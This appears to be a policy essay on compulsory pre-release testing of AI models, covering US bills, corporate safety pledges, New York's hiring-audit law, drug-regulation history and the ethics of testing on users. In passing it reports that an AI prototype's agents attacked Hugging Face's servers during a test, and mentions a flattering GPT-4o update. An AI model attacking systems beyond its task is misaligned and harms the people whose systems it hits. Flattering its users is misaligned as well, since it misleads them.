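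The verifier couldn't stop a release by itself. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a fresh finding, and the developer could challenge the order in court. Because this power covers only imminent risks, a model whose risks were serious but not imminent could go on sale while the verifier was still writing its report.

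The power would at least cover unreleased models, like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing AI systems in response to that attack.

The fines are also much larger than those in the states. A violation of the audit or reporting rules could cost $1 million for each day it continues, while a first violation in Illinois costs at most $1 million.

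OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company has backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. The bill went to two House committees on July 23 and was still there in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

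### The Senate

Some senators want to give the government more power to block releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, but the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. They had published no text by mid-September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by September 29.

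On the day Trump signed the accord, a Republican objection stopped Democrat Mark Warner's bill for mandatory reviews. Such an objection prevents a bill from passing quickly without a recorded vote, so it doesn't show how many senators would have supported the bill. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner intends to continue pursuing it.

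The bill closest to full testing before release is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any of these bills would normally need Trump's signature, and he promised on the day of the accord that the government would not limit AI development.

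A federal law could also weaken existing duties. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and the summary from Trahan's office lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The summary mentions no delay before this ban takes effect, but developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and hire their first auditors. California's duty to publish and follow a framework could therefore lapse up to a year before a federal one replaced it. If the bill became law during 2027, the Illinois audits might never begin.

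## Whether a legal duty leads to real testing, and what it costs

Even if testing before release is worthwhile and outsiders should check it, the law may not need to require either. Advocates of a legal duty also have to show that developers don't keep their voluntary promises well enough, and that a duty would lead to real tests at an acceptable cost. Several reviews have scored companies' promises. The effects of a duty are harder to judge because the audit laws for frontier AI are too new to have results. The best evidence comes from a New York law on hiring software and the long history of drug approval.

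### How well companies keep their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The first was to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

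A zero means the researchers found no public proof, so a company could score zero on a promise it had kept. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so the 53% probably understates how much they did. It is a better measure of how much the public can check. A company under pressure to launch has less reason to keep a promise that nobody can check. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would fulfil them and include a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

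A promise to publish something is easier to verify. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies that had published such policies by December 2025. But a published policy may commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these policies from 0 to 100% and gives "we may consider" less credit than "we will". This seems right, because a company that promises only to consider a measure can decide against it without breaking the promise.

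Vague terms also make it hard to settle disputes. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety document and published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Nobody had the authority to decide whether the commitments covered experimental releases.

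Companies can also change their pledges. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. The index also grades nine companies overall, based on seven reviewers' judgements across 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades cover safety practices in general, not how well companies keep promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, since anyone can compare the old and new policies.

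Pledges seem to have some effect on the leading companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores in the White House study, all at least 60%. But a legal duty would probably make the most difference at companies that don't care about their reputation for safety, because pledges affect them least.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the software. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

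impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software advances 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes an early check on whether employers were obeying the law. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 5% had published an audit. The law was only a few months old, and most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for other employers or in later years.

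Wright and colleagues explain that nobody can tell whether most employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two companies rent the same program, and one gives its score a weight of 60% and the interview 40% while the other does the reverse, the law covers only the first company.

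An employer may have published nothing because it doesn't use such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, is waiting for an auditor, or has paid for an audit and hidden the result. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law gives employers a reason to withhold a bad audit. It doesn't ban biased software or require anyone to fix it, so bad results carry no direct penalty, but applicants could use them as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500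 a year, and a lawsuit can cost much more.

The law did change some behaviour. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether that reduced discrimination, because human recruiters can be biased too and nobody has to audit them.

### Who looks for violations

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible city department examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never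 reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the city was checking only employers that had at least tried to comply. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But it relied on complaints, and applicants who didn't know that software had rejected them were unlikely to complain. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law doesn't give the department the power to do this, while the comptroller's staff concluded that it does.

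Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division.

New York's experience suggests that a law should be written so that whether it applies depends on facts an outsider can check. The frontier laws partly achieve this with thresholds for revenue and computing power, although outsiders can usually only estimate computing power. For hiring software, Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. They also want all reports in one public collection, where a missing report would be much easier to notice.

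Somebody then needs the staff and the power to investigate the missing reports. This applies to California too. Ziosi and her co-authors think the state still needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating AI.

Finally, a bad result should have a consequence, such as a deadline for repairs or a ban on using the system until it passes. But this gives companies more reason to hide bad results, so the penalty for hiding one has to be worse than the consequences of reporting it. If a city fines a company $1,500 a day for not reporting, the company is unlikely to volunteer evidence that could be used against it in a million-dollar lawsuit.

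### What happened with medicines

Medicines have a much longer record of compulsory testing. In 1937 the American company S. E. Massengill wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, as a liquid, so its chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test its safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Officials could seize the product only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

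The next major law followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. The older safety law had kept it off general sale in the United States, where Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly asked for better evidence that it was safe. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. The disaster was a good argument for testing safety before sale, but a weak one for requiring proof of effectiveness.

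The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. New drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. Peltzman estimated how much patients would have valued the missing drugs and compared this with the money they saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs. He reasoned that doctors would soon stop prescribing a drug that didn't work, so its sales would fall. Sales of older drugs showed little sign of this, so he thought few of them had been useless and the savings from the law were small.

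One reply is that doctors are slower to notice useless drugs than Peltzman assumed. The FDA reviewed drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, nearly a third, although some of these may have sold very little. Another reply is that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but further in the United States. The law therefore probably caused part of the decline that Peltzman attributed to it.

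Later evidence suggests that regulators can approve drugs faster without dropping the tests. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has had target dates for its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had taken away at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found the same year that drugs approved just before their target dates were more likely to have safety problems later.

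### Approving a bad product and delaying a good one

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by delaying a good one. People harmed by an approved product may appear on television, but those whom an earlier approval would have saved usually never learn this, so regulators get too little blame for delay. This biases them toward caution, while companies are biased toward early release because every week of delay costs them revenue.

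The following figures are invented. Suppose companies submit 20 medical AI systems. Nineteen are good, and each would save ten lives a month. One is harmful and would kill 1,500 people before anyone withdrew it. A one-month test has an 80% chance of catching the harmful system, and a twelve-month test has a 95% chance.

| Test | Lives lost to delay | Expected deaths from the harmful system | Total | Total if the harmful system would kill 15,000 |
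|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| One month | 190 | 300 | 490 | 3,190 |
| Twelve months | 2,280 | 75 | 2,355 | 3,030 |

The short test is best when 1,500 lives are at stake, and the long test is then worse than no test, but when 15,000 lives are at stake the long test is best by a small margin. A case for compulsory testing is therefore incomplete until its advocates say how long the test should take, and for which systems.

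Delaying an AI model will often do less harm than delaying a medicine. A patient waiting for the first treatment for her disease may have no other treatment, but someone waiting for a new chatbot can usually keep using the old one and misses only the improvements. Tests of AI models also take weeks, whereas clinical trials usually take years. But a new model may speed up medical research or find security flaws before criminals do, so even a few weeks' delay could sometimes do harm.

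### Cost and the advantage to large firms

Estimates of what AI rules cost differ widely. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and a small company with one high-risk system up to €400,000.

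Much of the difference comes from the quality-management system that the act requires. The think tank counted the full cost of building one, while researchers who had worked on the Commission's estimate replied that many companies already had one and that most AI systems are not high-risk. Both forecasts predate ChatGPT, and neither covers deep tests of a frontier model. The closest figure for such tests is the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in embedded evaluation over five years. Few start-ups could pay that, but it is small compared with what the leading developers spend on chips and training.

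The stronger economic objection is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A cost of €400,000 is 4% of revenue for a company with sales of €10 million, but 0.0004% for one with sales of €100 billion. Investors in start-ups, including Andreessen Horowitz, used this kind of argument against California's SB 1047. The disparity also makes some people suspicious when large companies ask for regulation. OpenAI now supports a federal audit requirement, and the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors.

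Lawmakers have mostly responded by exempting smaller developers, so the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act would fall on OpenAI and a few companies like it. But a small company can also build a dangerous system. Public funding for tests of small developers' riskier systems would address that risk better than an exemption.

Large companies disagree among themselves about the details, as do their critics. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported in June 2026 that industry, civil society and labour groups had opposed an earlier draft from two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan.

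### Open weights and foreign competition

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't control what others do with them. Mistral, a French company that publishes weights, made a related objection to its failing grade in the safety index. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and use its models and can add the safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

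Mistral can test the model it publishes and pay a team to try removing the safeguards, since some users certainly will. It would be unfair to hold Mistral responsible for every version a customer makes, so a customer that makes a large change could be responsible for testing the result. Publishing weights also makes independent testing easier, because researchers don't need the company's permission, but they can only start after release, when a recall is no longer possible.

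Others fear that strict rules will drive development abroad. US Vice President JD Vance warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The usual reply is that a law can apply to every system sold in a country, wherever it was built. A company that moved from California to Singapore would still have to obey European rules to sell in Europe.

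That reply works well for large markets but less well for small ones, which a company may leave, much as the employer stopped using hiring software in New York. It also doesn't cover models that a company or government builds abroad for its own use. A domestic testing law offers little protection against a dangerous foreign model that nobody sells. If that is the main worry, governments would need an international agreement.

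### Box-ticking and protection from lawsuits

An audit requirement can also produce paperwork that makes nobody safer. Brundage and colleagues support audits but warn that they could become a "checkbox exercise". For example, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that pass bias audits but still discriminate by race and role.

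An invented example shows one way to get such a result. A program advances 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants for office jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, the program advances 45% of both groups overall, and its impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. An auditor allowed to calculate only the overall ratio would have to pass the program. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming those the company picked.

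The most serious version of this objection is that a company could use a passed audit to defend itself in court. A patient harmed by the medical chatbot might sue, and the company could reply that an accredited auditor had approved it. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits.

In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a medical device blocks most state-law injury claims about the device's safety. A year later it held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not stop a patient from suing over inadequate warnings. So a testing law doesn't have to protect developers from lawsuits, but legislators need to say clearly whether it does.

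If all protection were removed, an honest audit could become evidence against the company that paid for it, as it can in New York. A reasonable compromise would protect a company from extra penalties if it reports a fault promptly and fixes it, while still letting injured people sue. Governments can also require audits in their purchasing contracts, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, especially for health and defence. A public hospital could do that for the medical chatbot now, without a new law.

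## When a user becomes a test subject

However well a company tests its chatbot, it will still learn something from the first patients who use it, as companies do with every product. A kettle maker learns from its customers' complaints, and nobody calls those customers test subjects, so learning from people is not enough to make them test subjects.

A user becomes a test subject, in the sense people object to, when three things are true:

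1. Her exposure to the system serves to find out whether it is safe or works.
2. The risk to her is more than trivial.
3. She has not agreed to take part.

A volunteer in a drug trial is also a test subject in the ordinary sense, but she has no complaint of this kind because she agreed to take part. The first condition is the hardest to apply, because developers always learn something from use. It seems reasonable to ask whether the developer is relying on users to answer an important safety question that is still open. Patients who use the chatbot are ordinary customers if pharmacists have checked its advice on painkillers and the company then watches for unusual answers. If the company skipped that check and is waiting for complaints, the patients are test subjects, even if nobody at the company calls it a test.

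### Five cases

Suppose the company offers a beta, or unfinished version, alongside the ordinary chatbot and warns that it may get doses wrong. A patient who chooses the beta has agreed to test it. The label "beta" without such a warning isn't enough to establish consent. Google kept the label on Gmail from 2004 to 2009, by which time tens of millions of people used the service and could learn nothing about its risks from the label.

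In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of a product. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* reports that social media platforms don't ask users for consent to these tests and rarely tell them, and that the risk is usually minimal. People shown one of two shades of a button face so little risk that they are not test subjects, but people asking about overdoses become test subjects if a company uses the same method to try out an unchecked model on them.

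A silent update is harder to judge. Someone who chose a chatbot in June has not agreed to the version that replaces it in December. He is merely uninformed if the company tested the new version properly before releasing it, but otherwise he is a test subject with no way to know it.

In October 2020 Tesla began giving selected customers a beta of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which required drivers to stay ready to take over. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could, for example, drive straight from a turn-only lane. Such errors could also endanger other road users, who, unlike the drivers, had not chosen to take part in the test.

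A bystander can be the person most at risk. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The definition should therefore use "person" instead of "user". That wording would also cover the staff of Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents attacked during a test.

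### Facebook's experiment

The best-known dispute over an A/B test concerns one that Facebook ran from January 11 to 18, 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds to find out whether people pick up emotions from posts they read. They reported the test in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Facebook then hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random from control groups.

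People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words they wrote, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts shifted the other way. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. Counting words is a crude measure of mood, because a post saying "I am not happy" contains a positive word. The result is good evidence that people's choice of words changed, but weaker evidence that their moods did.

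The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Forbes later reported that Facebook had added "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its rules on human research did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Verma, the journal's editor, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy on human research. He was still concerned that users may have had no proper chance to consent or opt out.

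It seems right to call the users in Facebook's experiment test subjects, though probably at low risk. Facebook's defenders can reply that it always decides which posts to hide, without users' consent. The hidden posts also stayed visible on friends' own pages. The average effect was trivial, but Facebook knew that only afterwards, and an average can conceal people who reacted badly. If one in 20 users had depression, the experiment included about 34,000 people with the condition.

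Facebook could have started with 1,000 adult volunteers in each group. The researchers would have missed an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which takes roughly 40,000 people in each group to detect, but they could probably have detected one six or seven times larger. They could then have ruled out a serious danger before involving anyone who had not agreed.

### Do people dislike the experiment or what is in it?

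Facebook often changes its feed without much protest, but it caused an outcry when it compared two versions. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Participants read about someone who gave everybody option A, gave everybody option B, or randomly assigned people to A or B to find out which was better.

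The first study described a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions, either on their ID badges or on a poster. Participants rated the appropriateness of the badge at 3.9 out of 5 and the poster at 4.4, but they rated a randomized comparison of the two at only 2.7. In a scenario about the design of self-driving cars, 12% of participants objected to one policy and 19% to the other, while 28% objected to comparing them.

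None of the stories mentioned consent. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about a comparison complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% made this complaint about a policy imposed on everyone, although the people under that policy had no more say. Health professionals also disliked the comparisons.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that people are often more suspicious of an experiment than of imposing the same untested policy without measuring anything. Avoiding experiments can also leave people worse off. The education company Pearson drew criticism for testing encouraging messages in its software on students without their knowledge, but the test showed that students who got no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts instead, it might have given everyone the worse version.

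In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) replied that these ratings can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. They imagine giving people a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert, but 60% will object to a random draw between them. A fair test therefore compares the experiment with the option each person likes least. Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so the critics had to pair ratings from different people. For seven of the nine scenarios, they estimated an average rating of 3.44 for the least-liked option and 3.48 for the experiment.

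They thought the other two scenarios were flawed. For example, the hospital director who compares badges with posters appears to withhold a possibly life-saving reminder from some patients for no stated reason. In their own six studies, summarised in *Critical Condition*, people accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if its subjects had not consented.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, all except the one about self-driving cars, the experiment scored below people's own least-liked policy. Overall, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, and 44% ranked the experiment worst, while 37% ranked it best.

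Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by a team that varied the wording and recruited in several countries. The team found experiment aversion only when it repeated an original study exactly. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the team changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which mattered. Probably some people do dislike being compared, and how many depends a good deal on how the researcher describes the comparison.

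Meyer's argument matters less for AI than it may seem, because it concerns two options that would each be acceptable to give to everyone. A company that tries a new model on half its users is usually comparing a version it knows with one it doesn't. If giving the new one to everyone would be wrong, people who object to the test are not under an illusion.

### Half the users or all of them

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, each have ten million users and a new model that nobody has tried. The old model seriously harms one user in 50,000 each month. Neither company asks its users before giving them the new model. Alder gives it to a random half of its users for a month, counts the people harmed in each half, and then gives everyone the safer model. Birch gives the new model to everyone without counting the people harmed.

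The new model might turn out to harm one user in 10,000 a month, or only one in 100,000. This is how many people each company would harm in a year:

| | New model is worse | New model is better |
|---|---|---|
| Alder: half the users, then the safer model | 2,800 | 1,250 |
| Birch: all the users, no measurement | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| Keeping the old model | 2,400 | 2,400 |

Birch does slightly better than Alder if it is lucky, and far worse if it isn't. Alder's unlucky users face the same monthly risk as Birch's, but for one month instead of twelve. Alder does not seem to wrong its users more than Birch does, unless counting the harm is itself an injury.

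Birch puts all its customers at the risk that Alder limits to half, and protects nobody by doing so. This weakens the objection that Alder uses half its customers as instruments for protecting the rest. A better criticism is that Alder can see the harm building up. If the new model is worse, then after a week Alder will have counted about 115 people harmed by it and only 23 harmed by the old one. If Alder carries on for the full month to get a tidier result, it knowingly harms people, so measuring harm creates a duty to stop early.

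Birch's users may not be test subjects under the definition above, because nobody is using them to find out anything. This is no credit to Birch, since a user can be in a worse position than a test subject.

Alder still wrongs its users by not asking them and by starting with five million. It could have started with 100,000 informed volunteers. If the new model was worse, it would have harmed about ten of them in the first month, compared with two under the old model. That difference would be enough reason to stop the trial, and the total number of users harmed that year would then be about 2,410. A trial this small couldn't show that the new model was better, because the difference between one case and two is too small to be evidence, so Alder would have to expand the trial in steps. It would also have to measure harm rather than approval, unlike OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o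 update.

### Van de Poel's conditions

The philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is therefore an experiment on society, even if nobody planned one. He cites a European expert group that worried, in a 2007 report, about citizens being enrolled in "experiments which are not called by name".

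He doubts that individual consent can settle whether such an experiment is acceptable. It may be impossible to identify everyone affected. Each of them would also have a veto, however large the benefit to everybody else. And with a new technology, the information people need in order to decide may not exist yet. So he went through three codes for research on human beings, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted their rules into 16 conditions under four principles of medical ethics:

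- **Avoiding harm:** The people responsible first use every other reasonable way to learn about the risks. They monitor the results while protecting privacy, and are able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They contain the risks, scale up deliberately, avoid locking society into the technology, and don't weaken its ability to cope with surprises.
- **Doing good:** It is reasonable to expect social benefits, and responsibilities are clear.
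- **Respecting autonomy:** The subjects know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. A democratically legitimate body has approved it.
- **Justice:** Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or gain particularly from the technology. Risks and benefits fall fairly, and any harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated.

Van de Poel thinks a stronger moral reason can override any of these conditions, and he does not offer them as a checklist. A developer can therefore nearly always claim that a product's benefits outweigh a missing safeguard. The first condition is probably the hardest to argue away, as in the example of the painkiller questions, which pharmacists can check in advance.

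### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that patients pay from $4.99 a month. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that checks a weekly sample. The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

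The Utah pilot does well on containing risk and scaling up. Most mistakes with an acne cream cause sore skin, which heals when the patient stops using the cream. Patients can leave the pilot and see a doctor instead. A public body approved the pilot, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the state is monitoring it.

The stages are short, however. If the physician finds no unsafe prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get an unsafe prescription before any doctor looked at it. After 500 cases without an unsafe prescription, the limit falls to 0.6%, or about one patient in 167. That may be acceptable for creams but would not be for heart drugs. Progress to the next stage also should not depend on the number of patients alone.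 If the physician overruled the AI 20 times in the first 100 cases, the obvious response would be to require physician approval for another 100.

The first 100 patients probably face little more risk than they would with an online doctor, provided that the physician sees the original photographs and answers and has time to disagree. Patients 101 to 500 come closest to being test subjects because they may use a cream before anyone has checked the decision to prescribe it. Whether they are test subjects depends on what they knew. Telling them in one sentence at sign-up that a doctor will review the prescription only after they get it would do more for consent than several pages of terms.

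Van de Poel's first condition also applies here. Some acne creams are unsafe during pregnancy, so the AI needs to ask every patient about pregnancy. Nolla can check whether it does so on 1,000 invented patients, without exposing a real patient to the risk.

Fairness is harder to judge because the low price will tend to attract people who can't afford a dermatologist, so poorer patients may bear more of the early risk. But they also have the most to gain, since many would otherwise get no prescription.

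*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work. Leaving a job is much harder than leaving an acne service, so an employee who objects to a manager's new system may have no realistic way to withdraw.

### Consent in European trials

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets companies test certain high-risk systems, such as hiring software, on real people before the systems go on sale, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) explains. The Act sets a strict standard for these tests.

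Under Article 61, the company must get each participant's informed consent before the test. SpringLex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* defines this as consent that is freely given, specific, unambiguous and voluntary, from a person who already knows everything relevant to the decision. The company must explain the purpose of the test, how long it will last and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. Participants may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking would make the test impossible, but they must not have any negative effect on participants. The rule's start date was August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*.

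Article 61's consent requirement is strong but narrow. A company that tries its hiring software on 200 applicants needs consent from each of them, but once the software is on sale, employers can use it on 200,000 applicants without asking for consent under this article. The law is therefore stricter about a small measured trial than a large unmeasured rollout, and Meyer's participants also found the trial more troubling. The difference is partly justified, because software on sale should already have passed the required checks. But a general-purpose chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, so its maker could try a new model on random European users without needing their consent under Article 61.

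### Whether accepting the terms is enough

Most companies rely on their terms of service instead. Clicking "I agree" hardly meets Article 61's standard for consent, because the terms don't describe a particular test and anyone who refuses them usually loses the whole service. Few people read them, either. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network, 98% missed clauses in its terms, including one that required handing over a first-born child as payment.

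Companies have reasons for not asking users to consent to each test. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), a study of ways to fight abuse on a social network, argues that a special consent process would take a lot of engineering, that people might behave differently if they knew about the study, and that those who agreed might not be typical users. The engineering argument is weak for a company that can redesign its product every week. The other two are serious, because a biased test could lead the company to release a worse system to everyone.

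The chatbot's maker could partly solve this problem by asking users once, in plain words, whether they are willing to try new versions before general release, and then randomly assigning versions to those who agree. Because the volunteers wouldn't know which version they had, knowing about the test would distort their behaviour less. They would still not be typical users, but they could reveal severe faults before anyone else encountered those faults.

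Companies can also run a proper trial when they choose to. OpenAI and MIT ran one to study whether chatbots affect loneliness and emotional dependence. According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), an ethics board approved the study, participants gave explicit consent, and each received $100 for completing it.

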